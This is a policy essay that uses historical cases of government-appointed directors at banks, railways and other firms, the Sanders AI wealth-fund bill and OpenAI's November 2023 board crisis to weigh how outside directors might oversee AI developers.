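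A bank's size was the only factor that consistently predicted whether the Treasury would appoint directors. Matching banks on size makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot show what effect directors would have had at the small banks where the Treasury seldom sent them. A small bank might have benefited more from an experienced banker, or its managers might have found it easier to ignore one.

Perhaps the best sign that the Treasury directors were useful is that banks often kept them after leaving the program, when they no longer had to. Of the 26 directors, 16 stayed on, three left before or soon after their bank's exit, and the other seven served at banks that merged or went bankrupt. A bank that saw its Treasury directors as a punishment would presumably have removed them as soon as it could.

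On balance, the directors probably did no harm and may well have helped. But they and the shareholders both wanted a profitable bank with fewer bad loans, and it was the managers who lost pay. A safety director at an AI developer might ask for a delay that also costs shareholders money, so she should expect much more resistance. The evidence on the threat of imposed directors applies more easily to AI developers, because the threat depends only on managers disliking a loss of control.

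### A right the Treasury seldom used

By September 2013 the Treasury had used its right to appoint directors at only 15 of 132 eligible banks. DS News quotes the program's special inspector general (SIGTARP) as saying the Treasury "appeared to be abandoning" its efforts to enforce that right. Saigon National Bank in California had missed all 17 of its payments by early 2013 and refused an observer, but it was not among the banks that received directors. In total, 12 banks refused an observer and 48 accepted one.

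Mücke and colleagues suggest reasons for this restraint. Searching for directors took time and money, and the government did not want to appear to be taking over the banks. It also needed banks to join the program, and some might have refused public money if taking it made them more likely to lose control. These were sensible concerns in 2008, but the last one no longer applied after the program closed to new banks in December 2009.

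A smaller program for lenders in poor communities had similar problems. It allowed the Treasury to appoint directors after a lender missed eight payments. *Banks and Credit Unions in Tarp’s CDCI Program Face Challenges* (2014), a report by the inspector general, SIGTARP, describes one lender that had missed 12 payments and still had no appointed directors. The Treasury did not ask to send an observer to another bank after it missed six payments, and that bank later failed.

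### Ireland, AIG and Yes Bank

Ireland guaranteed the debts of its main banks in September 2008 and soon placed public interest directors on their boards. The directors included Alan Dukes and Dick Spring, both former party leaders. The appointments were part of the rescue, so a bank could not avoid them by behaving better, and they had none of the deterrent effect of the American clause.

It is unclear how much the Irish directors achieved. The banks had made most of their bad loans before the directors arrived, so the huge losses that followed are weak evidence of how well they did their job. An official inquiry led by Peter Nyberg did not assess the directors' work, because the period it covered ended in January 2009, only weeks after the first of them took their seats.

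In at least one dispute, the Irish government relied on its funding of a bank rather than on the directors it had chosen. In December 2010 Allied Irish Banks, which had state-chosen directors on its board, planned to pay about €40 million in bonuses that it believed the law required. It cancelled them only after the finance minister said that it would otherwise receive no more public money.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in September 2008 and received a right to nearly 80% of the votes. In early 2009 it placed that stake in a trust with three independent trustees, who held it for the Treasury's benefit. The New York Fed chose the trustees but could not tell them how to vote.

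The trustees helped bring in several new directors in 2009, and AIG eventually repaid the government, which made a profit. The repayment also depended on far larger sums of public money and on recovering markets, so the trust probably deserves little of the credit.

The power to replace directors gives trustees little control over a particular decision. In March 2009, in the AIG trust's early weeks, AIG paid $165 million in bonuses, which caused a public outcry. The trustees could replace the directors, but they did not run the company or approve its payments. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the same kind of power over a majority of Anthropic's board, and would have the same difficulty if it learned of a decision after managers had acted.

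AIG missed four quarterly dividends on other preferred shares that the Treasury held, which gave the Treasury the right to appoint two directors. In April 2010 it appointed Donald Layton and Ronald Rittenmeyer, even though the trustees held most of the votes. An AI developer could have a similar arrangement, in which a trust normally elects the directors and a government may add one after a serious breach.

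The Reserve Bank of India, which supervises the country's banks, can appoint additional directors to a bank's board when it thinks the public interest requires them. In May 2019 it appointed R. Gandhi, one of its former deputy governors, to the board of Yes Bank, a large private lender. The Reserve Bank had earlier found that Yes Bank was understating its bad loans, and had refused to let the bank's co-founder, Rana Kapoor, stay on as chief executive.

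Less than ten months later, in March 2020, the Reserve Bank removed the entire board, limited withdrawals to 50,000 rupees (about $700) per depositor and put an administrator in charge. State Bank of India then led a rescue. Yes Bank soon reported that about 19% of its loans were bad at the end of December 2019, up from about 7% three months earlier.

The bank had made the loans before Gandhi arrived, so he did not cause these losses. He may have helped the Reserve Bank understand how bad the position was, but one director could not raise the capital that Yes Bank needed. Nothing public shows what he asked for or whether his colleagues listened. By the time the Reserve Bank had enough evidence to justify appointing a director, Yes Bank may already have been in too much trouble for one director to help.

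### Replacing the board

European Union law lets supervisors do more than add a director to a bank's board. Under the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014, a supervisor can remove a bank's managers if its finances deteriorate significantly or it seriously breaks the rules. If new managers would not be enough, the supervisor can appoint a temporary administrator, normally for no more than a year. The administrator either replaces the board or works alongside it, and the supervisor can require a board that stays in place to get the administrator's consent for certain decisions.

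The European Central Bank appointed three temporary administrators to run Banca Carige, an Italian lender, in January 2019. The bank's shareholders had failed to approve a plan to raise capital, and most of its directors had resigned. The administrators ran the bank for about a year, until it had raised new capital and its shareholders had elected a new board.

A special manager has even more power, taking over the powers of both the board and the shareholders. The authorities can appoint one once a bank is failing and they have begun resolution, the legal process for restructuring the bank or winding it down. By law, the manager must pursue the aims of resolution, which include keeping essential services running and protecting depositors and public money. This duty overrides any conflicting duty under company law, so a special manager does not have the divided loyalties of an ordinary government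 nominee.

An administrator who works alongside the board would suit an AI developer better than one who replaces it. The developer's managers would keep running the company, but would need the administrator's consent to release a model or give it access to more systems. Replacing the whole leadership would be riskier than at a bank, which keeps its loans if its managers leave, because an AI developer depends on researchers whom competitors would be eager to hire. Few public officials could run such a company, and even a careful administrator might make it less safe if the people who understood its security systems left.

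Bank supervisors can use such strong powers partly because they already receive detailed accounts from every bank and there are agreed measures of financial health. A government would need comparable information about AI developers before it could justify removing a board to a court.

### What could trigger a seat at an AI developer

A missed dividend is an unusually good trigger for appointing directors. Both sides know the date and the amount in advance, and the appointer only has to check whether the payment reached its account. Nobody has to judge how serious the failure was, and the managers cannot say they did not know about it.

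An unreported safety incident is much harder to establish. Someone has to learn that the incident happened, decide that it was serious enough to report, and find out when the company knew. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand it until July. Under a rule requiring a report within 72 hours, the deadline might have run from either date. The company could argue for July in good faith, but a company that wanted to hide something could make the same argument.

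Managers will also weigh the cost of reporting against the chance that somebody finds out. Suppose reporting an incident would cost them $5 million, and they would pay $20 million to avoid an outside director. If the discovery of a concealed incident always brought in a director, they would do better to report when the chance of discovery was above 25%. Whistleblower channels and outside evaluators can raise that chance.

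An outside director should be appointed when a company fails to report an incident, not because the incident happened. If each report made an appointment more likely, managers would have another reason to hide the next incident.

The table compares some possible triggers.

| Trigger | Who would notice | How the company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled safety report arrives late | The appointer, on the due date | Send an uninformative report on time |
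| The company releases a model before an outside laboratory has tested the final version | The laboratory and the public | Call the release an update |
| The company refuses an evaluator access that it had promised | The evaluator | Dispute what it promised |
| The company does not report a serious incident within 72 hours | A victim or an employee, if anyone | Say the incident was minor or that it did not know |
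| The company breaks its own safety policy | Mostly employees | Rewrite the policy |

A late report is the closest equivalent to a missed dividend. The contract should list what the report must contain, such as every completed safety test, the version of the model tested and any serious incident since the last report. An outside auditor could check a sample against the company's records. Some judgment would still be needed, but the appointer would at least know on a fixed date whether the report had arrived.

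In the Treasury's smaller program, lenders had to report each year on how they had used the public money. SIGTARP found that 83% did so in 2010 but only 33% in 2012, and that the Treasury took no action against lenders that didn't report. To avoid a similar lapse in enforcement, an AI developer's conditional seat should take effect automatically unless the appointer publishes its reasons for waiving it. The appointer would also need a list of approved candidates in advance. The Treasury lost time because it didn't design its selection process until after banks had become eligible.

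Six failures are too many to allow an AI developer. The bunching at five suggests that companies will use much of any allowance they get, and a developer could release several models in the time it takes to miss six quarterly reports. But a single late report might be an honest mistake, and an appointer would hesitate to impose a director for it. The appointer could instead send an observer, whom the company could not refuse, after one late report and impose a director after a second within a year. Releasing a model without the promised outside test is serious enough to justify imposing a director the first time.

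The company should also have a realistic way to remove the director. Most banks in the Capital Purchase Program had to pay all their missed dividends before the Treasury lost its right to appoint directors, which may be why their behaviour worsened again after the sixth missed dividend. A smaller group of banks could end the right by making four payments in a row. An AI developer could likewise regain the board seat by submitting four complete reports in a row on time, so that each report would bring it closer to removing the director.

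The other directors could outvote the new director, so the contract could also give her the 30-day hold on releases. Managers would then have more to lose by breaking the reporting rule, and she could use the hold if they broke it anyway.

The banks accepted the Treasury's clause because they wanted its money. A government could include a similar clause when it lends to an AI developer, provides land for a data centre or places a large order. A developer that wants nothing from the government would have little reason to sign, and founders with most of the votes could refuse even if other shareholders disagreed. The government would need a law to impose the clause on those companies.

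Even a well-designed conditional seat would not stop a company's first serious mistake. At a bank, a few missed dividends usually give warning before a collapse, but an AI developer could file every report on time until it released a dangerous model. A conditional seat is therefore more useful as a supplement to a permanent outside director than as a replacement.

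## The competence and political aims of government appointees

When the US Treasury appointed directors to troubled banks, it mostly chose experienced bankers. Other governments have filled board seats with ministers, party officials and friends of the president. A government may want a company to be safe, but it may also want to protect jobs, support local projects or reward a retiring politician. A seat on an AI developer's board would be an attractive reward, and the company's products could be useful to the government making the appointment.

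### Politicians on German bank boards

Before the financial crisis, Germany's large state-owned banks lent and invested in the same markets as private ones. Their owners put politicians and civil servants on the supervisory boards, which choose and monitor the managers. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) asked whether these appointments had worsened the banks' losses.

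The study used the career histories of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 German banks with assets above €40 billion, 13 of which were state-owned. Each member could score up to 14 points: three for education, six for financial experience and five for management experience. For example, members scored one point for having worked in a bank and another for having worked in American financial markets. The table covers only the owners' representatives, because the employee representatives' histories were often incomplete.

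| Owners' representatives | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians or senior officials | 5.8% | 48.1% |
| Had worked in a bank | 36.7% | 14.2% |
| Had worked in financial markets | 36.7% | 10.1% |
| Had worked in US financial markets | 20.9% | 2.6% |
| Had a business or economics degree | 27.3% | 20.1% |

Across both kinds of bank, the politicians were about as likely as the other owners' representatives to have a degree in business or economics (24% compared with 22%), but much less likely to have worked in financial markets (3% compared with 27%).

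Hau and Thum then added up the losses that 25 of the banks reported for the period from January 2007 to September 2008. State-owned banks lost an average of 1.7% of their assets and private banks 0.43%. One bank, IKB, accounts for much of this gap. It lost more than 10% of its assets, and Hau and Thum count it as state-owned although the state bank KfW held only 38% of it before the losses. Without IKB, the state-owned average falls to 0.93%, which is still more than twice the private figure.

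The main regression relates a bank's losses to its board's financial experience, on a scale from 0 to 10:

log(losses / assets) = *a* + *b* × log(1 + experience score)

The estimate of *b* is −1.083, so a board that scored 2 would have had losses about 36% smaller, relative to assets, than a board that scored 1. Education and management experience had no clear relationship with losses.

This alone does not show that inexperience caused the losses. A reckless chief executive might have caused them and also arranged for weak directors who would not interfere. To test for this, Hau and Thum used two "instruments", factors that affect the board's experience but that the chief executive cannot control: the share of politicians on the board and whether the state owned the bank. The results barely changed, which is good evidence against this explanation.

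However, the method can isolate the effect of inexperience only if state ownership and political appointments affected losses in no other way, which is probably untrue. Some observers thought the state-owned banks had no profitable business of their own and bought risky securities to make up for it. Even expert directors might have struggled to prevent that. Low pay for managers is a less likely explanation, because executives at state-owned banks earned only about 9.5% less than those at private banks of similar size, and banks that paid their executives more tended to lose more.

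From 2009, German law required a bank's supervisory board as a whole to have the knowledge and experience to do its job, and let the financial regulator BaFin check this. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) scored board competence again in 2023 at the 17 banks that remained. Scores had risen slightly, but the public banks were still far behind, and BaFin had rejected very few candidates since 2010.

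Hau and colleagues also list later research from other countries. Most of it links directors' financial experience to better results, although a study of 20 Chinese banks linked management experience to worse results. They concede that none of this is direct evidence that competent boards improve results, but ask why successful banks would pay for competent boards that contributed nothing. Successful banks may have competent boards because able people prefer to join a well-run bank.

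A law that requires only "expertise" on an AI developer's board would probably achieve as little as the German law. It should instead require experience that an outsider can verify, such as five years spent testing models for dangerous abilities or protecting computer systems against attack. A former technology minister with an engineering degree might have neither kind of experience.

### The chairmen of Spain's savings banks

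Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, had no shareholders. Local governments, depositors, employees and founders chose the boards, and the chairmen had important executive powers. By July 2009, after the building boom had ended, the share of loans in trouble ranged from under 2% at some *cajas* to over 7% at others.

*Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (Cuñat and Garicano, 2010) compared these figures with the backgrounds of the people in charge. Loans take years to go bad, so the current chairman may not have been in charge when they were made. Cuñat and Garicano therefore averaged the backgrounds of everyone who had chaired a *caja* since 2001, weighted by their time in office. A *caja* chaired for six years by a banker and for three by a lawyer with no banking experience counted as two-thirds experienced. The table gives the results for 37 *cajas*, adjusted for size.

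| Chairman's background | Associated rise in the share of bad loans |
|---|---|
| No postgraduate study | 0.96 percentage points |
| No banking experience | 1.24 percentage points |
| Earlier public office | 0.82 percentage points |
| All three | 3.0 percentage points |

About 4% of the average *caja*'s loans were bad, so a *caja* whose chairman had all three disadvantages would have a figure of about 7%. Property lending may explain part of the difference, since *cajas* whose chairmen had banking experience or postgraduate education had put about six percentage points less of their lending into property.

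The result for public office is the weakest of the three. When the study considered public office alone, the result was roughly half as large and no longer statistically significant. *Cajas* run by former politicians had also earned somewhat more than others in 2006. They might have taken risks that were profitable until the crash, but they had not lent more to property developers, so it is unclear what those risks would have been.

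The number of politicians on the whole board predicted performance poorly. The three Basque *cajas* had very political boards and little property lending. When the study controlled for them, a larger share of politicians was associated with more bad loans, but Cuñat and Garicano thought the evidence as a whole showed no clear effect.

Two savings banks (*cajas*) in Andalusia illustrate why expertise may matter more than political independence. Braulio Medel, who had run Unicaja since 1991, was an economist with a doctorate. A rule against former politicians would have excluded him because he had been the region's deputy economics minister. Under his leadership, 2.9% of Unicaja's loans were bad. The same rule would have allowed the last three chairmen of CajaSur, which had links to the Catholic Church. They were priests trained in theology. At CajaSur, 7.8% of loans were bad, and the Bank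 of Spain took it over in 2010.

Cuñat and Garicano say they cannot prove causation. The places with the biggest building booms might also have chosen less qualified chairmen for some unrelated reason, although *cajas* of similar size in the same region performed very differently. The sample was also small. The study left out Caja Castilla-La Mancha, which the Bank of Spain had already taken over and whose bad-loan rate of 17.3% was based on different accounting. Including it would have made the result for postgraduate education statistically insignificant.

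According to LSE, José Manuel Campa, then Spain's secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the study had contributed to a move towards professional and more independent boards. It was reasonable for the government to act without better proof, because asking for qualified chairmen does little harm even if the study exaggerates their effect.

### A congressman at the Union Pacific

Congress gave the Union Pacific Railroad land and loans to build much of the first railway across the United States. In return, the president could appoint two of its directors from 1862, a number raised to five in 1864. These directors could not own shares in the railway, and the 1864 law required at least one of them to sit on every committee of the board.

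In 1864 the railway's vice-president, Thomas Durant, bought a dormant finance company and renamed it Crédit Mobilier. According to HistoryNet, he used it to overcharge the railway for construction. Several of Crédit Mobilier's investors also sat on the railway's board, so they were on both sides of the contracts. In 1873 a congressional committee put the profit on the most lucrative contract at almost $30 million.

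James Brooks, a New York congressman, became a government director in 1867. He obtained shares in Crédit Mobilier and put them in his son-in-law's name. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* began with allegations that another congressman, Oakes Ames, had bribed colleagues with such shares. The House censured both men in 1873.

The law had stopped Brooks from owning shares in the railway, but the profits were going to its contractor. A similar rule for AI developers would have to stop directors and their close relatives from owning shares in chipmakers, cloud providers and data centre builders, as well as in the developer itself.

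### The president's three directors at Comsat

Congress authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962 as a private company that would run the American part of a global satellite network. The president appointed three of its 15 directors, with the Senate's consent. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected the remaining six. If the two groups disagreed, the president's three directors would have the deciding votes.

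The law did not, however, give these three directors any special duties. Herman Schwartz, a law professor, wrote about them in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1965, when Comsat had barely begun operating. Over the next two decades, presidents used the seats largely to represent interest groups. The White House (1975) announced that President Ford would nominate George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO union federation, and reappoint Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors. After Meany died, President Carter chose another AFL-CIO officer to replace him (Carter, 1980, *Communications Satellite Corporation Nomination of Thomas R. Donahue*). President Reagan chose the businessman Justin Dart, a friend and supporter, according to the Reagan Library's *Nomination of Justin Dart To Be a Member of the Board* (1982).

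The president's appointees were able people, and a union leader might well notice things that a telephone executive would miss. But Comsat needed a director with a clear public task. In COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), the company's secretary recalled that the telephone companies were its main owners and also its main customers and competitors. Some people inside Comsat thought its future depended on keeping its largest customer, AT&T, happy. The president's appointees were well placed to ask whether that was also good for the public, but no law gave them that duty.

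AI developers deal with companies that supply their computing power, own their shares and build competing models. A government that appoints a director should therefore write down which questions the director must ask. Otherwise it may only add another interest group to the board.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders. Until 2004, the president appointed five of the 18 directors at each company to one-year terms, and often gave the seats to political allies. Rahm Emanuel, a former adviser to President Clinton, sat on Freddie Mac's board for about a year in 2000 and 2001. The company later had to correct its accounts for that period. A director who arrives with no experience of housing finance and leaves a year later has little chance of finding an accounting problem.

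President George W. Bush stopped appointing directors to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2004, and Congress abolished the seats in July 2008. Two months later, the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, took control of both to prevent their collapse. The president's directors had been gone for years, so they did not cause the final crisis and had no chance to prevent it.

The regulator's control of the two companies gave it the powers of their shareholders and directors. In March 2025 Bill Pulte, President Trump's appointee to head the agency, dismissed 14 of the companies' directors within days of taking office. He also made himself chairman of both boards. One of the new directors at Fannie Mae, an engineer who worked for Elon Musk, left after about a day.

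Pulte then supervised two companies whose boards he led. If either board had made a dangerous decision, he would have been responsible for correcting a board that he led himself. The head of an AI safety regulator should not serve as a director of a company that the regulator supervises, though the regulator could appoint someone else.

### Lower Saxony's seats at Volkswagen

The German state of Lower Saxony owns about 12% of Volkswagen's shares, which carry 20% of the votes. It fills two of the 20 seats on the supervisory board. Major shareholder decisions need more than 80% of the votes, so the state can block them.

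In September 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated in emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Lower Saxony's two seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board were held by its premier, Stephan Weil, and its economy minister, Olaf Lies. Weil said he had learned of the fraud from the news, and there is no evidence that either man knew earlier. Having two votes on a board does not help a government stop a fraud that engineers hide from the board.

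The state also had reasons not to make difficulties for Volkswagen. The company is the state's largest private employer, and a premier who wants to win elections must care about its factories. The state's two directors and the ten employee representatives together held 12 of the 20 votes, enough to protect jobs against the wishes of the other shareholders.

Weil's two roles conflicted in October 2015, when he had to address the state parliament about the scandal. His office first let Volkswagen check a draft of the speech. He later defended this as a way to avoid factual errors and legal harm to the company, both of which a director has to consider. But members of parliament were relying on him to hold Volkswagen to account.

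A regional government with a seat on the board of an AI developer would face the same temptation if the developer were building a huge data centre in its region. A safety agency with no responsibility for jobs or economic growth would be a better choice to fill the seat.

### Half the stock of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June 2026, would give the US government far more influence over AI developers than any of these companies' public directors had. Each large AI company would pay a one-time tax of half its stock to a public fund. According to his office's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics. A company such as Alphabet would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other operations.

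Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $350 billion, partly as direct payments of roughly $1,000 to every American.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and use its votes to block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. One member would need expertise in AI safety and another in managing large funds, and others would represent labour, privacy and public safety.

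It is less clear whether the public would get board seats. Before introducing the bill, Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board" in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The later summary and press release mention only voting shares.

If every share carried one vote, holding half of them would let the commission block a merger or a change to the company's charter. But shareholders do not vote on whether to release a model, so the commission would need directors to influence a release. Even with four of eight board seats, it could not withdraw a permission that managers already had.

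The bill would also take shares in exact proportion to the company's existing equity, which works well for ordinary shares. But Anthropic's founders and its trust each control the company through a single special share, which can't be split in half. The bill would let the Treasury secretary write rules for such cases.

Another weakness is that the commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. For example, a commissioner could lawfully support a risky release because it would keep the company solvent. Safety needs priority over the other goals if the purpose is to prevent accidents. The commission should also have more than one member who understands AI safety.

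In early December 2026 the bill was still a proposal. It will lapse if it is not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

### A stake without a seat at Intel

The Trump administration has taken a very different approach to public ownership. In August 2025 it agreed to take a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using subsidies already promised to the company. The government received no board seat or special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

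Intel's managers could still hardly ignore the president. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his links to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump, kept his job and agreed to the sale. This kind of influence isn't recorded in board minutes or votes, so the public cannot tell what the government asked for. A government-appointed director would at least have a legal duty to the company, and other directors could challenge her at board meetings.

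If the government took a stake in an AI developer on Intel's terms, it would share in the profits but have no formal say over safety. The same could be true of funds that AI companies have proposed. Sanders cites OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund and Anthropic's for national funds "with stakes in AI". A fund that held shares without votes could spread the wealth from AI, but it would not help prevent a dangerous release.

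The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government consent rights and a director but no claim on the profits, which makes it a better model for safety than a stake that carries a claim on the profits without those powers.

### An owner that profits from the risk

The best argument for government-appointed directors is that the public would suffer from an accident. Private shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, while a government has to answer to the people who would be hurt, at least those who can vote. An elected government also has a better claim than a founder or a self-appointed trustee to decide which risks people should accept, and voters who dislike the directors it appoints can vote for a different government.

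Owning shares could in theory make the government a more balanced judge, since it would share in both the gains and the harm. In the earlier example, a release would bring in $1 billion but cause expected damage of $5 billion. The federal government already takes 21% of a company's profits in tax. If it also owned half the shares, it would be entitled to about 60 cents of each extra dollar of profit, or about $600 million from the release. A government that counted everyone's losses would still refuse the release, because the expected damage far exceeds that gain.

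A government might count only the damage within its own borders. If less than about 12% of the damage fell there, the release would look profitable to the government even before counting the benefit to users. The money would also arrive every year, while the accident might happen under a later government or never. Once a government had promised every citizen $1,000 from AI companies, a director who wanted to delay a valuable model would be threatening a popular payment.

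There is already some evidence that revenue can weaken a safeguard. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The United States had restricted such chips on national security grounds. The administration may have thought these chips were too weak to matter, but the payment did not reduce any risk they posed.

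The simplest solution is to separate the right to appoint a director from the right to a share of profits. A public body could hold one special share that elects a director and pays no dividend, much like the one Anthropic's trust holds. If the government also wanted income from AI, it could use taxes or a separate fund with no voting rights. It would still gain from the industry's growth, but the officials who chose the safety director would not manage that money or answer for its returns.

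Elson (2017), a corporate governance scholar, considers governments that hold shares and board seats bad for the other directors and ultimately for investors, because their aims can differ sharply from the usual aim of increasing the value of the shares. An AI safety director would be appointed largely to pursue such different aims, but investors should at least know in advance which decisions this affects. They would worry much less about a director with power over releases and security than about one who could also move a factory or choose a supplier.

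### One appointer on rival boards

The Sanders bill would make one commission the largest shareholder in almost every major American AI company. The commission's fund would own half of each company, so it would not benefit when one cut its prices to win customers from another. A price war would reduce the fund's value, and its directors would have little financial reason to encourage one.

There is some evidence that shared owners can weaken competition. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that US air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same investment funds owned shares in rival airlines. Other economists dispute the finding. The funds' stakes were also well below half, and a public commission with a duty to promote fair competition might behave differently.

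US law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors. Antitrust officials have also applied this ban to investment firms that put different people on competing boards. A law that created public directors would have to settle whether they were exempt from the ban.

A common appointer could help safety, however, by requiring every developer to run the same test at the same time. Foreign companies could still gain from the delay, but the largest American developers could no longer use competition with each other as an excuse for skipping the test.

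A single appointer could also make the same mistake at every company. Suppose it decided that one kind of cyberattack was impossible and told all its directors not to spend time on it. If five separate appointers had chosen the directors, one of them might have disagreed and found the danger. Directors at different companies should therefore have their own technical assistants and be free to demand more than the common tests. The appointer should publish those tests so that outsiders can point out what is missing.

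The bill's threshold could also harm competition. A start-up worth $4 billion would lose $2 billion of its stock when its yearly AI receipts reached $200 million, so its founders might hold back sales or sell the company before then. A rule based on the abilities of a company's models would be harder to administer, but it would not penalise a small company for selling more of a harmless product.

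### When the government changes

A new president or minister may want a different kind of director. That is part of democratic control, since voters should be able to change AI policy. But a director who expects to lose her seat after the next election has little reason to begin a three-year investigation. If the president can remove her at any time, she also has a reason to avoid decisions that would annoy the president.

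Fixed, staggered terms would help prevent a new president from quickly replacing the majority of the seven members of Sanders's commission. The seven governors of the US central bank have 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president can normally fill only two places in a four-year term unless governors leave early. The summary of the bill includes no term length and no limit on the president's power to dismiss members.

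Such limits may also fail when a president challenges them. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court let the dismissal of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, take effect while it considered her case. A safety director would be more secure if an enforceable contract between the company and the appointer also protected her seat.

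Alternatively, an independent body could appoint AI developers' directors, much as trustees held the government's stake in AIG. Scientific academies, state governments and consumer groups could each choose some of the body's members, so that no single election would change all of them.

However, voters could not easily remove an independent body that chose directors badly. Its experts might also come from the companies whose boards they were filling, since those companies employ many of the people who understand the technology. An independent panel could instead publish a shortlist of people with verifiable safety experience and no financial ties to the industry, and an elected official could choose from it. The official would still be accountable to voters for the choice but could not appoint an unqualified friend.

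## What happened when directors at AI developers faced risky decisions

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since made public emails, text messages and testimony about those days, so this is the best-documented clash between directors and management at a large AI developer.

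### Five days at OpenAI

The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The four also removed Brockman from the board.

For at least a year, Sutskever had thought about removing Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the technology chief.

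Sutskever said in a deposition that he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, for various reasons. On the previous board of nine, four votes would have been one short of a majority.

GeekWire, a technology news site, reconstructed much of what followed from more than 200 court documents.

| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | The four directors tell Murati that she will be interim chief executive |
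| Friday 17 November | They dismiss Altman. Brockman and several researchers resign |
| Saturday 18 November | Microsoft prepares a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues |
| Sunday 19 November | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft says it will hire Altman |
| Monday 20 November | More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to leave, and Sutskever signs their letter |
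| Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to Altman's return and to new directors |

That Tuesday, Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible directors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He later acknowledged that he objected because of their ties to competitors, according to another GeekWire report. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. He testified that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his views.

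The new board consisted of D'Angelo, former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The result suited Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as Meyer argued in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (2023). Altman faced an investigation of his conduct when he returned, but he and Microsoft had both helped choose the directors who would oversee it.

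### Whether safety was the reason

The board's only public explanation for dismissing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Fortune (2024) reported that the review also found that the board had been free to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

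OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. But Toner and McCauley, who had strong reason to contradict the review, described their motives similarly at the 2026 trial. Toner attributed Altman's removal to a pattern involving his honesty and resistance to oversight rather than to a single cause, according to Fortune (2026). Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News reported.

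Safety mattered to the directors indirectly. The Mendocino Voice reported McCauley's testimony that she had come to doubt whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever thought Altman's conduct would not help anyone create safe AI. The directors had concluded that they could not supervise a chief executive whose reports they did not trust. That would have made it hard to stop a dangerous model later, though they were not trying to stop one at the time.

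The board also handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that it had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, according to Good Morning America. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had relied on second-hand information and had not spoken to several people named in his document. He had kept the document from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

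That fear may have been reasonable, but it left the board unable to check its own case. A board in this position needs a law firm that it hired in advance and that does not report to the chief executive. The firm could interview staff about several subjects at once so its questions would not reveal the plan.

### Why four votes were not enough

A board can dismiss a chief executive with one vote, but it then needs the cooperation of staff, investors and suppliers to keep the company running. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, all three groups could have left together.

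Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching their pay and shares would cost about $25 billion. That averages roughly $32 million per employee, although some surely held far more than others. Employees who signed the letter risked little, because their shares would keep their value if Altman came back, and Microsoft offered them similar jobs if he did not. Those who supported the board might have ended up with shares in a company with almost no staff.

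The directors gave staff almost nothing to weigh against this, and did not publish any examples of what Altman had done. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and WilmerHale found that the board had not foreseen that its decision would destabilise the company. Nadella said he never received a proper explanation either, and testified that he had worried about a mass departure of employees, according to The American Bazaar.

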